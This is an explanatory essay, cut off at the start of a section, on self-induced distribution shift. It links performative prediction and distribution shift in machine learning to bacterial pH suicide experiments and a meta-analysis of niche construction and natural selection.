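# Self-induced distribution shift: when capable agents change the environments their habits were tuned for

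## What it means for an agent to change its own environment

Self-induced distribution shift is a change in the situations an agent meets, caused by the agent's own behaviour. Bacteria, people and AI systems all produce it. It matters because habits tend to work only in conditions like the ones that shaped them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with an everyday example, the car park after a concert. An accident has half-blocked the main road, so a navigation app that looks for the fastest route recommends a small cross-country road. If a handful of drivers follow the advice, they get home early. If most of the car park follows it, the small road jams and the advice becomes wrong, because it relied on traffic there staying light.

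Agents differ in influence, which is how much their behaviour can change the conditions they later face. According to one argument about advanced AI, agents that gain influence will keep changing the world so that their habits no longer fit it, and will become less predictable as they do. Testing this argument requires some terms, mostly from machine learning but also from biology.

### Distributions, heuristics and mismatch

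A distribution describes which situations occur and how often. Distribution shift is a change in which situations an agent or model meets, or how often it meets them, compared with the data it learned from. Often the change has an outside cause. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash predictor that learned from summer data and then encounters snowy roads. The paper mainly studies shift caused by an algorithm's own behaviour, which it calls "auto-induced", meaning the same as "self-induced".

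A change in the environment is self-induced if it would not have happened without the agent. This is easy to judge for snow, which would have fallen anyway, but much harder for traffic in a city where traffic grows every year regardless and half the drivers use an app.

Self-induced distribution shift threatens heuristics, which are learned or evolved rules of thumb that work because they fit regularities in a particular environment. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, whose definition appears in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, stress that a heuristic ignores part of the information so that decisions can be made faster and with less effort, with little loss of accuracy. *Embodied and embedded ecological rationality* illustrates this with a hungry visitor in a strange town who wants sushi, finds that 3 of the 14 nearby restaurants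 serve it, and chooses among those three on price. The visitor uses two cues and ignores everything else about the restaurants. This method works because the restaurants differ from one another. If all 14 sold the same fish at the same price, it would not help the visitor choose.

Mismatch is the loss in performance when a heuristic operates in conditions unlike those that shaped it. Biologists use the word in a closely related sense. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* defines it as a deviation in the environment that leaves a trait unable, or less able, to produce the effects for which selection favoured it.

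Shift does not always bring mismatch, and Krueger and colleagues give an example of desirable shift. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions will, if it works, make its own predictions false, because the drivers brake. Scoring it only on the accuracy of its crash forecasts would penalize it for every crash it prevented, even though it would score well on reducing road deaths. So whether a self-made change counts as damage depends on what the agent is for, and a claim of mismatch has to specify a measure of performance.

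### Which part of the distribution moves

Machine-learning researchers write x for a model's input and y for the right answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) is the product of two factors, either of which can change: P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), how likely each answer is to be right given that input.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons. The inputs look different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same input now has a different right answer. The chapter's example is the word for soft drinks, which varies by region in the United States, so a translation system that uses the right word in one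 region will be wrong in another.

Engineers can often correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions, which requires only the new inputs, not the correct answers for them. This works only if every kind of input in the new conditions had some chance of appearing in training. An agent that creates unprecedented situations breaks that requirement, because there are no old examples to reweight. Concept shift is harder to correct. In the worst case, the inputs look exactly as before but the right answers have flipped, so engineers can't detect the change from the inputs and have to collect new answers.

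An agent's own actions can change both P(x) and P(y | x). The same chapter describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default, and who starts lending on that basis. To use invented numbers, suppose that of 100 applicants, 50 wear Oxfords, of whom 45 would repay, and 50 wear sneakers, of whom 25 would repay. Lending only to Oxford wearers gives a default rate of 10%. The sneaker wearers then learn of the rule and buy Oxfords. P(x) has changed because all 100 applicants now wear Oxfords, and P(y | x) has changed because the chance that an Oxford wearer repays has dropped from 90% to 70%. The default rate triples to 30%, although the applicants' finances are unchanged apart from the cost of the new shoes.

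### Two fields that found the same loop

Biologists study this loop between agent and environment as niche construction, in which organisms change or choose their surroundings in ways that alter the selection acting on them or on others. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) traces the observation to Darwin's books on earthworms and corals, and the modern argument to the biologist Richard Lewontin. A beaver's dam changes the selection on many beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease, and it can outlast the animals that built it, so later beavers inherit the lake. The change need not benefit the organism that makes it. Snails in the Negev desert, for example, produce soil as a by-product of eating lichens that grow inside rock. Biologists agree that such changes happen, but they disagree about whether niche construction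 should count as an evolutionary process in its own right. They also disagree about what the term covers. Laland and colleagues include moving to a new place, while *How Individualized Niches Arise* reserves the term for altering the surroundings and calls moving niche choice. This distinction matters little for the fit between habits and conditions, because an animal that moves to a new valley changes the conditions it faces under either definition.

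Economics and computer science have a corresponding idea called performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. The history in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023) begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Standard machine learning theory assumed that data come from a source no model can affect, until Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model in use in 2020. A prediction's influence can make it less accurate, as when a forecast of light traffic draws more drivers onto the road. It can also make the prediction more accurate, as when a video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner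 also point out that a predictor can therefore do well either by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) applies the biologists' term directly to AI. Language models write text, and some of it enters the data that later models learn from, so the models partly build the world their successors must track.

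The analogy is loose, though, especially about what adapts. Natural selection changes the mix of beavers over generations, but it does not make any single beaver better suited to its lake. Training changes the parameters of one model, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to lower its score on whatever measure of error its developers chose. A model in use may not adapt at all. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a smart cat door whose detector learns to recognise cats and is never updated after it goes into a customer's house. Large language models with fixed parameters are less rigid than a cat door, since they respond to whatever text they get. But according to Dalla Riva's analysis, examples in the prompt do not enlarge the set of world states that such a model can tell apart, although changing its parameters for a particular task can.

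Adaptive lag is the delay between a change in the environment and the adaptation of those living in it, and it varies widely across these cases. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) note in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that AI can implement in days a policy change that might take an organisation months, while skills, laws and customs take weeks to years to change. They also argue that the harder an agent exploits a pattern in past data, the faster others adapt in ways that destroy the pattern. The shoe-shop rush is an example. But the claim depends on the environment containing parties who gain by adapting, as loan applicants do. It doesn't apply to a dammed river, which has no incentives to respond to.

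### Three kinds of predictability

Someone who calls an agent unpredictable may mean its actions, the outcomes it causes, or how well it performs. An agent can easily be predictable in one of these ways and unpredictable in another.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives a traveller to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The traveller cannot predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. A reader's comment beneath the essay gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. The room's temperature is easy to predict months ahead, but it is hard to predict when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and the number of guests. The thermostat keeps the temperature steady by varying its actions. If the heating ran on a fixed timetable, its actions would be perfectly predictable, but the room would be too hot on some days and too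 cold on others.

How well an agent performs is also separate from how predictable its performance is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average success, 62.5%, on roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. One system's failures depend closely on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can decide whether to get in. Two of the others fail in no pattern that a simple rule can capture, so a passenger cannot safely plan around them. It is also possible to predict how well an agent will perform without predicting what it will produce. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech may hope the wording is surprising but want to be sure beforehand that the speech will persuade and will not offend.

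Measurements of real AI agents also show related properties varying separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general research chores and one of simulated customer service. Across repeated runs, the agents chose similar types of action but varied their order. Their success was also inconsistent, even for recent models. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate, had improved noticeably. On the research tasks, however, the agents' ability to tell which attempts had failed had not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse.

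Their formula for the consistency of outcomes shows how this can happen. For each task they take the share of successful runs, p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent that solves every task three times in five, and always reports 60% confidence, is therefore perfectly calibrated but almost completely inconsistent. Its long-run performance is easy to predict, but its next result is close to a coin toss. These benchmarks record each outcome only as a pass or a fail, which blurs the distinction between what an agent brings about and how well it does. Every run also repeats the same task, so the scores don't measure what happens to an agent in an environment that its own earlier work has changed.

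### Four questions for every case

The cases range from acid-making microbes to software agents that write their own tools, and four questions make them comparable.

1. What did the agent change? It may have altered the situations that turn up, the right responses to them, or both. The navigation app changed the traffic on one road. The lender changed what people wore and, with it, what shoes revealed about credit.

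2. Did the change move conditions towards or away from what its habits need? The app's advice moved traffic away from the light conditions that made the advice good. A thermostat moves the room towards the temperature it was set up to hold.

3. Who adapted, and how fast? It could be the agent, its descendants, its developers or the people around it. In the lender's case the applicants adapted first, and the model went on using a rule from before the shoes changed hands.

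4. Which kind of predictability rose or fell? The lender's model ends up approving everyone who walks in, so its actions could hardly be easier to foresee. The bank still gets a nasty surprise when the repayments fall due.

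## Bacteria that change the acidity of their surroundings

Bacteria are a simple first case because a population in a flask can transform its own conditions within a day, and much of the change can be described by one number, the pH. The pH scale measures acidity. A pH of 7 is neutral, lower values are acidic, higher values are alkaline, and each unit is a tenfold change in hydrogen ion concentration. Bacteria excrete acids when they break down sugar, and many species release ammonia, which is alkaline, when they break down urea or amino acids. Each species grows best at a particular pH and may die if the pH moves too far from it.

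Ratzke and Gore (2018), in *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, grew 119 strains of soil bacteria in a medium containing glucose and urea. Nearly all of them shifted the pH from its starting value of 7. A species can raise or lower the pH, and it can grow best at a high or a low pH. Ratzke and Gore found a species for each of the four combinations.

| Species | Effect on pH | Grows best at | Effect on its own growth |
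|---|---|---|---|
| *Lactobacillus plantarum* | Lowers it | Low pH | Helps |
| *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* | Raises it | High pH | Helps |
| *Pseudomonas veronii* | Raises it | Low pH | Harms |
| *Serratia marcescens* | Lowers it | Around pH 8 | Harms |

To measure each species' pH preference separately from its effect on pH, the researchers grew each species for 24 hours at a range of pH values. They used little food and a lot of buffer, a chemical that soaks up added acid or alkali, so that the cells could hardly change the pH.

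Their model of the feedback has two equations. The first gives the growth of a population of density n:

dn/dt = n(1 − n/K)(g(p) − δ)

Here K is the highest density the medium can support, p is the concentration of hydrogen ions, δ is a death rate, and g(p) is a bell curve that peaks at 1 where p suits the species best. Ratzke and Gore set δ to 0.5, so the population shrinks whenever g(p) is below half its peak. In the second equation, p changes at a rate proportional to n, rising for acid producers and falling for alkali producers, within fixed limits. Growth therefore leads to more growth when the cells move p towards the value that suits them best, but when they move it away, each additional cell speeds up the decline.

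### Two species that both raise the pH

*C. ammoniagenes* and *P. veronii* both split urea into ammonia, which makes their medium more alkaline. This helps *C. ammoniagenes*, but only if there are enough cells to raise the pH sufficiently. Ratzke and Gore started cultures at pH 6, too acidic for the species to thrive, at a series of densities, each two-thirds of the one before. Every 24 hours they moved a tenth of each culture into fresh medium at pH 6, so the surviving cells had to raise the pH again. Dense cultures managed this and persisted, while sparse ones died out. Ecologists call such a minimum density a strong Allee effect. When the medium started at pH 7, without the added glucose and urea, every culture survived because the cells didn't need to raise the pH.

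*P. veronii* prefers a lower pH, so the ammonia it produces harms it. Its cultures started at pH 7 with an optical density of 0.02, a measure of how much light the cells scatter. They grew at first, but after one day Ratzke and Gore found no cells able to form a colony. The culture was still cloudy because dead cells scatter light too. Without the extra glucose and urea, the pH rose only slightly and the population survived, so the starting conditions did not cause the deaths.

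Buffering helps only populations that are harmed by their own effect on their surroundings. Raising the concentration of phosphate buffer from 10 to 100 millimolar (mM) kept *P. veronii* cultures from dying out over repeated rounds of growth and dilution. But it raised the minimum density *C. ammoniagenes* needed to survive, because the cells had to produce more ammonia to get the same rise in pH.

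The buffer often had little effect on the final pH, but it delayed the change, so the cells spent less of each day in harmful conditions before the next transfer to fresh medium. *P. veronii* therefore survived partly because an experimenter replaced its medium every 24 hours. Without these transfers, the same buffer might only have delayed the population's death.

### Ecological suicide

In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) studied self-made extinction more closely in a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus*. When fed 1% glucose, the bacteria secreted organic acids that lowered the pH from 7 to about 4, which they cannot survive, and within 24 hours no viable cells remained. The researchers called this "ecological suicide", a term that describes the outcome without implying intention. In an ordinary population crash, numbers overshoot the food supply and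 later recover at a lower level, but here the medium could no longer support any cells.

Harsher conditions could keep the bacteria alive by limiting their growth. With less glucose, the population stayed smaller, hardly changed the pH and survived. Moderate doses of the antibiotic kanamycin, of alcohol or of salt had the same effect, though all three are standard ways of killing bacteria or stopping their growth. High doses killed the cells directly, while with no dose the cells grew until their acid killed them.

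Density worked the same way. At 26 mM of phosphate, dense starting cultures died within a day while sparse ones grew, the reverse of the Allee effect in *C. ammoniagenes*. A denser population changes its surroundings more in both species, but this helped *C. ammoniagenes* survive and killed the other species. Predicting mismatch therefore requires knowing the direction of the change as well as its size.

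The outcome was predictable at 10 mM, where every *Paenibacillus* culture died on the first day, and at 100 mM, where every culture reached the same density day after day. At 26 mM, cell numbers swung up and down from one day to the next, because a crowded day left few survivors and a sparse day left many. Replicate cultures followed very different paths. The cells had the same metabolism at all three concentrations, but the outcome was unpredictable only in the range where a small difference in starting density decided whether the acid reached a lethal level in time.

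To find out how common the effect is, Ratzke and colleagues picked the 22 strains that changed pH most out of the same collection of 119. Their published counts cover 21 of these:

- 5 died with little buffer and grew with more, the mark of ecological suicide.
- 4 survived with little buffer but grew better with more.
- 11 grew about equally well either way.
- 1 grew better with little buffer, so its own pH change helped it.

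About a quarter of the strongest pH changers were suicidal, but the share among soil bacteria in general is probably lower. All the bacteria tested also came from a single grain of soil weighing about a milligram. However, the sugar level and cell densities were within the range found in soil, and the soil resisted pH change slightly less than the laboratory medium did. A shaken flask is still an unusual habitat, because all the cells share the same liquid and none can leave.

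### Whether evolution rescues them

Ratzke and colleagues speculate that natural selection may have favoured such self-destructive habits. A cell that burns glucose quickly outgrows a neighbour that burns it slowly, and both suffer equally from the resulting acid, so restraint puts a cell at a disadvantage and benefits its neighbours. In a popular account, *Consumed to death*, Ratzke and Denk compare this with people who keep polluting although they know it will end badly. But people can foresee the harm and sometimes agree to stop, whereas nothing in a *P. veronii* cell represents the future pH. The bacteria's extinction is therefore no evidence about what an agent would do if it could foresee the damage or learn from a narrow escape.

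Some bacteria counteract changes they make to their surroundings before those changes harm them. *Burkholderia glumae*, which causes a disease of rice, releases ammonia when it feeds on amino acids and then neutralises it with oxalate, an acid. It makes the oxalate in response to two signals, a chemical that builds up as the population gets denser (quorum sensing) and the ammonia itself. Kang, Kwak and colleagues (2026) discovered the second signal when they identified the protein that senses it, in *Bacterial sensing and response for neutralization and detoxification of environmental ammonia*. Mutants without a working sensor grew normally in a medium where no ammonia built up, but grew worse as the researchers added more ammonia, while ordinary cells grew normally throughout. Mutants without quorum sensing grow faster than ordinary cells at first, until the alkalinity stops them. The oxalate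 response is itself a heuristic, and it works without any cell having to work out the consequences because crowding and ammonia have reliably come before harm.

Evolution can also remove this defence. Goo, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Lethal Consequences of Overcoming Metabolic Restrictions Imposed on a Cooperative Bacterial Population*, disabled part of the metabolism of *B. glumae* and found that mutants with a broken regulator gene arose and spread. The mutation relieved the cells' metabolic stress, but it also switched off the genes for making oxalate, which protects the whole population. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes earlier experiments on another soil bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, in which cells that exploit the cooperation of others sometimes spread until the population crashed or died out.

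If the population lasts long enough, though, evolution can help in two ways: by changing what the cells tolerate, or by changing what they do to their surroundings. Mougi (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in microbial interactions*, modelled the first. The model measures pH from −1 (most acidic) to +1 (most alkaline), and a species can shift its preference away from its natural optimum, but pays for the shift in slower growth. In a fully alkaline environment the preference settles at

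p* = (c·p̄ + θ)/(c + θ)

where p̄ is the natural optimum, θ is the sensitivity of growth to pH, and c is the cost of shifting. With θ = 3 and c = 5, values that Mougi uses, a species with an optimum of −0.1 evolves a preference of about 0.31. Its growth rate in alkaline conditions rises from about 3% of the maximum to about 10%. That is a real improvement, but a partial one, since the cost stops the preference well short of +1. Mougi also finds that when two species push the pH in the same direction, this kind of adaptation prevents both from driving themselves extinct.

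*Wide-ranging consequences of priority effects governed by an overarching factor* reports that yeasts living in flower nectar quickly evolved resistance to the acidity that bacteria create there, but apparently grew less well at neutral pH as a result.

Experiments with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* provide evidence of both kinds of adaptation. In *Using TraDIS as a complementary approach to long term evolution*, researchers moved five populations into fresh medium at pH 4.5 every day for about five months, and each day the cells' waste raised the pH to about 8.8. All five populations became fitter in this cycle than their ancestor. In another experiment, *E. coli* starved of phosphate changed how it affected the medium. The bacterium normally excretes acetic acid. *Characterization of acetic acid-detoxifying Escherichia coli evolved under phosphate starvation conditions* describes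 evolved strains that produced little of it, followed by strains that took over the population by feeding on the acid already in the medium.

Evolution could not have saved *P. veronii* in its weakly buffered flask, because every cell was dead within a day. Evolution can rescue a population only if useful mutations spread faster than the harm builds up. Mougi (2024), in *pH Adaptation stabilizes bacterial communities*, finds something similar in a 30-species model, where communities persist more often when they adapt faster. Mougi notes that the existing experiments on pH and coexistence involved no evolution, so this prediction still needs a test.

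### Neighbours and new places

A species that shifts the pH in the opposite direction can act as a buffer. When Ratzke and Gore grew *P. veronii*, which raises the pH, in 65 mM phosphate, it died alone but survived with *S. marcescens*, which lowers the pH. They also looked for conditions in which each species would die alone but both would survive together. Their model predicted this for a narrow range of settings, but they did not find any such conditions. In weakly buffered medium, however, *P. veronii* killed *L. plantarum* as well as itself.

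Solé, Maull and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Ecosystems*, describe a proposal to keep acidity stable more dependably by combining an acid producer with an alkali producer. Acid conditions would favour the alkali producer and alkaline conditions the acid producer, so the mixture would counteract any outside change in acidity.

A population might also escape the conditions it has made. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) simulated this in *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, using agents that inherit four traits: the environmental state they prefer, how much variation they tolerate, how fast they mutate, and how much they raise or lower the state of the place where they reproduce. The simulated world has one or more niches, which are separate patches of habitat. Half of any change to a niche carries over to the next generation, and the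 agents then add their own changes.

The population died out in all ten runs with a single niche, in four of ten with 20 niches, in three of ten with 50, and in two of ten with 100. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier conclude that populations go extinct only when there is a single niche, but some of their populations died out with more than one. Ten runs per setting are too few to show that 100 niches are safer than 20, although the difference between one niche and many is hard to attribute to chance.

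In half of the single-niche runs, the population died out even though it was raising the state of its habitat, which in this model lets the habitat hold more agents. The agents altered the habitat further every generation, and conditions became too changeable for them to keep up, even though they evolved a wider tolerance and kept mutating quickly. With many niches, a population could leave a niche it had spoiled and return later. Half of the alteration fades each generation, so only about 3% is left after five generations without occupants. The bacteria in the flask had nowhere else to go, and escaped the conditions they had created only when someone moved them to new medium.

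## Nests, burrows and the steadiness of self-made environments

Many animals offset changes in their surroundings before the changes harm them, much as *Burkholderia glumae* neutralises its own ammonia. Biologists call this counteractive niche construction, and they contrast it with inceptive niche construction, which introduces a new condition. *Types of niche construction*, an online guide, describes how many wasps and bees counteract cold by working their muscles to warm their nests, and counteract heat by placing drops of water on the nest surface to evaporate. *Niche construction in ecology* describes an inceptive case, in which one group of wasps evolved better paper for building nests. This apparently had large effects on where they lived, how big their colonies grew and how complex their societies became.

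Counteractive construction keeps conditions close to those that shaped an animal's habits, so it should prevent mismatch. Inceptive construction can cause mismatch, at least until the animal or its descendants adapt. The same kind of structure can play both roles at different times. Paper nests were new to the first wasps that built them, but a wasp that hatches in one today descends from a long line of wasps that lived in them.

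### Inside a termite mound

*Termite mound architecture and climate control* (Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues, 2025) reviews measurements from several species. The temperature in the nest, the inner part of the mound where the queen lives, varies by 0 to 4°C over a day, while the air outside can vary by up to 20°C. Termites keep the nest temperature steady mainly through where they build and how they shape the mound. Size also helps, because large mounds have less surface for their volume and so warm and cool more slowly. Nest temperatures ranged over 2.5°C in large mounds and 6°C in small ones.

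Hotter surroundings still make a hotter nest inside a termite mound. *Termite mound architecture regulates nest temperature* reports measurements from a few mounds in 2015. In February and March, daily average nest temperatures were above 27°C on most days, both in mounds with visible openings and in closed ones. In June and July, the two closed mounds averaged 25 to 28°C, while an open one averaged 21 to 24°C.

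Controlling temperature can also make another condition worse. In cold climates, a termite nest's thick walls keep heat in but let less carbon dioxide out. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues explain that high carbon dioxide can slow the termites' metabolism, so the colony gives off less heat and the nest cools despite its thick walls.

Other species come to rely on such structures. In *Organism-Constructed Environments are Different*, the biologist Kevin Laland describes the heath monitor, a lizard that lays its eggs in termite mounds. Parts of its range in southern Australia are too cold for the eggs without the mound's insulation, so the lizard can live there only while termites keep building.

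### How steadier conditions should affect selection

In *Niche construction, sources of selection and trait coevolution* (2017), Laland, Odling-Smee and Endler argue that organisms which regulate their surroundings also make natural selection steadier. Selection in the wild often changes direction, and they cite Peter and Rosemary Grant's long study of Darwin's finches on one Galápagos island, where selection on body size and beak shape changed several times. The Grants concluded that nobody could have predicted at the start what the birds would be like at the end. A breeder, by contrast, favours the same trait year after year. Laland and colleagues expect the steadiness of selection in constructed environments to fall between the two.

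The predictions differ for the two kinds of construction. Well-established counteractive construction should weaken selection. New, inceptive construction should at first produce unusually strong selection, which then weakens as the population adapts and uses up its genetic variation. For example, bugs that move into birds' nests should at first evolve faster than other bugs, then more slowly.

Testing this requires a measure of selection, and the usual one is the selection gradient, written β. It is the slope in an equation that relates fitness to traits:

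w = 1 + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + error

Here w is an individual's relative fitness, meaning its survival or number of offspring divided by the population's average. Each z is a trait, measured in standard deviations from the population's mean. Suppose the gradient for leg length in a bird population is 0.2. A bird whose legs are one standard deviation longer than average has 20% higher fitness than the average bird, provided its other measured traits are average. With a gradient of −0.2, its fitness would be 20% lower, and with a gradient of zero, leg length would make no difference on average.

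Selection gradients can be much larger when people control which animals breed. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* reports that in a line of fish bred for large size, being 1 mm longer raised relative fitness by 56%, a gradient of 1.39 per standard deviation of length.

A large gradient suggests mismatch, because it means the average member of the population would do better with more or less of the trait. A small gradient is weaker evidence of a good fit, since the trait may have little effect either way. Gradients also compare individuals only with others in the same population, so they miss harm that falls on everyone equally. If a population of cells produces enough acid to kill every cell in the flask, there are no differences in survival to measure, even though the mismatch is severe.

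### The meta-analysis

In *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection*, Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2019) tested the predictions about regulated environments by pooling selection gradients from published studies of wild populations. They started from existing data sets and considered about 300 further studies. They excluded estimates of sexual selection and estimates without a standard error.

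They sorted the gradients by the main source of selection on each trait. They called a source constructed if organisms had made or chosen it and kept it within bounds, as with a nest or burrow. They called it non-constructed if organisms had little or no control over it, as with the weather, and mixed if both influences were clearly present. The builder could be a different species from the one measured. Mites in a bird's nest, for example, benefit from the same steady temperature as the birds.

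| Gradients repeated over | Non-constructed | Constructed | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 534 (20 studies) | 48 (3 studies) | 463 (12 studies) | 1,045 (26 studies) |
| Places | 102 (9 studies) | 71 (2 studies) | 84 (3 studies) | 257 (11 studies) |
| Pooled | 640 (28 studies) | 119 (5 studies) | 471 (13 studies) | 1,230 (34 studies) |

Some studies contributed to more than one column, and some gradients contributed to both of the first two rows. The main results exclude borderline cases, which reduces the pooled total to 1,164, but including them did not change the findings.

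Laland and Odling-Smee, two leading advocates of niche construction theory, were on the team, so independent coding was important. Clark and Deffner, who had not published on the subject, coded the data separately without seeing the gradients' values. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.91 for the data repeated over years and 0.95 for the data repeated over places. Almost all the disagreements were about whether a source was constructed or mixed. The team also included Endler, whom Laland describes as a self-professed sceptic of the theory, although Endler had co-written the predictions.

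To separate real changes in selection from noise, Clark and colleagues split each gradient into four parts:

β = μ + u + m + e

The first part, μ, is the average for the category. The second, u, is how far a given trait in a given population departs from that average. The third, m, is sampling error, which makes estimates from small samples vary even when selection is constant. The last, e, is the change from one year or place to another. Clark and colleagues compared the variance of e between categories, after combining constructed and mixed sources because so few sources were purely constructed.

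Selection varied much less between years where organisms had at least some control. The 99% credible intervals for the two categories, the ranges that should contain the true values with 99% probability if the model is right, did not overlap. The result held whether organisms had built something or had only chosen a habitat or food source, and whether the builder was the species under study or another one. It also held when the analysis included only studies containing both categories. The team then ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random tenth of the data deliberately miscoded, and the 95% intervals still did not overlap in 98.3% of them.

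Selection was also weaker, but the distributions for the combined and non-constructed categories partly overlapped. Purely constructed sources differed more clearly from non-constructed ones, and mixed sources fell in between.

Selection again varied less between places in the combined category, but the estimates were very uncertain. When the team used only studies containing both categories, selection instead varied more where organisms had some control. This comparison should be fairer because it reduces differences between research teams and species, but very few studies qualified. Clark and colleagues put little weight on either spatial result. When they cut the data on years down to the size of the data on places, the difference between categories disappeared in 28% of runs, so the spatial data may have been too sparse to show a real effect.

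### How much the result can bear

The difference in year-to-year variation is smaller in practice than it may sound. *Directional selection in temporally replicated studies is remarkably consistent*, an earlier reanalysis that allowed for sampling error, found that selection generally changes little over time. Clark and colleagues' more detailed model is consistent with this. Most traits in both categories varied little from year to year, but more of the highly variable ones were in the non-constructed category. The main difference therefore seems to be that regulated environments have fewer large swings, which are uncommon in any environment.

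The steadiness is also closely tied to the weakness of selection, because gradients that stay near zero cannot differ much from one another. Clark and colleagues found that the reduced variation came mainly from differences in the strength of selection and less from differences in its direction. They also calculated the share of all variation that lies between traits and populations instead of between years, and it differed only slightly between the categories. Suppose that without construction the variance is 0.03 between traits and 0.01 between years, and that construction cuts both to a fifth. Selection is then much steadier from year to year, but the share stays at 75%.

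Very little of the evidence concerns environments that organisms fully control. Only 48 of the gradients repeated over years had purely constructed sources, and they came from three studies of three species. Mixed sources made up 91% of the combined category. Clark and colleagues expected mixed sources to fall between the other two in how much selection varied from year to year, but they did not.

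Clark and Deffner generally accepted what the original researchers believed was driving selection, so their high kappa shows that they read the studies in the same way, not that the studies were right. A biologist who sees selection swing from year to year may look for a cause that also swings, such as rainfall. Studies with the most variable selection would then tend to be coded as non-constructed, even by coders who never saw the numbers. Randomly miscoding a tenth of the data would not reveal this kind of error.

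Clark and colleagues call their analysis "provisional rather than definitive" and recommend experiments that measure both kinds of selection in the same population. No one appears to have published a direct replication since. Lake Tanganyika may offer a natural setting for such experiments. *Habitat Differences in Resource Density and Distribution Affect Ecology and Life History* describes beds of empty shells there. One species of fish gathers the shells into clusters in some areas, while the beds remain continuous in others, so researchers can compare fish living in the two.

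### The dispute over niche construction theory

Clark and colleagues' study grew out of the long argument over whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right. Laland, an advocate, and four sceptics set out both sides in *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips et al., 2014).

The sceptics define an evolutionary process as one that changes how common different genes are in a population, and they count four: natural selection, random drift, mutation and migration. A beaver's dam, like a change in climate, can alter which genes do well, but natural selection is the process that then makes those genes more common. Laland prefers a broader definition, which includes anything that systematically biases selection. On this view, a dam differs from a change in climate because inherited or learned information guides the building, often in the same direction for generations.

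Some critics also object to how the theory's advocates describe their opponents. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* quotes a review by the biologist Brodie, who accused the advocates of attacking a straw man and said biologists already knew that organisms affect the selection acting on them. The disagreement continues, but *Through Time and Across Traits*, published in August 2026, identifies a point both sides accept: selection on a lineage that alters its environment depends partly on what that lineage did before. Self-induced distribution shift requires only this, so it does not matter here which definition of "process" prevails.

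A more important disagreement in the 2014 paper is over whether organisms tend to change their surroundings in their own favour. Laland holds that they do, at least in the short term, because selection or learning would eliminate activities that harmed the organism on average. The sceptics see no reason to expect this, and point to parasites that compete for resources inside a host and so kill it sooner. Laland accepts that effects can build up over generations until a helpful activity becomes harmful.

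Clark and colleagues' results support Laland's view that organisms can make selection steadier, but they cannot show how often organisms do so. A source of selection counted as constructed only if organisms kept it within bounds, which would exclude bacteria that acidify their medium until they die. The results therefore describe what happens when regulation works, in populations that lasted long enough to be studied.

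### When the change is new

The prediction about inceptive construction remains untested because only eight gradients in the data concerned new kinds of modification, too few to analyse. Nests and burrows are steady partly because selection has had a long time to remove designs that failed, but it has not had that time when an organism changes its surroundings in a new way.

Building something new can also solve one problem while creating others. Laland and colleagues give the example of a spider's web, which catches more prey but exposes the spider to birds. Some spiders have since evolved defences, such as building dummy spiders on the web. The first spiders to spin webs would have been exposed without these defences.

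The best available evidence on new environments comes from cities. Laland and colleagues cite research showing that many species change faster there than in natural surroundings, which is consistent with their prediction about inceptive construction. But Clark and colleagues point out that this research measures changes in traits, which can result from differences in individual development as well as from selection. Most of these species also had no part in building the cities, so the shift they experienced was not self-induced.

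## Humans in the world they built

Humans have probably changed their own surroundings more than any other animal. By 2020 the concrete, metal, plastic and other materials people had produced outweighed all living things on Earth, according to an estimate cited in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (Longman and Shaw, 2025). If animals that change their surroundings tend to become mismatched to them, humans should be the most mismatched of all. Some researchers think they are, while others argue that people fit their surroundings unusually well because they made them.

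Humans have this influence more as a species than as individuals. Someone who lives beside a motorway probably had no say in where it went, so a change that humans caused can still be outside most people's control.

### The adaptive-lag hypothesis

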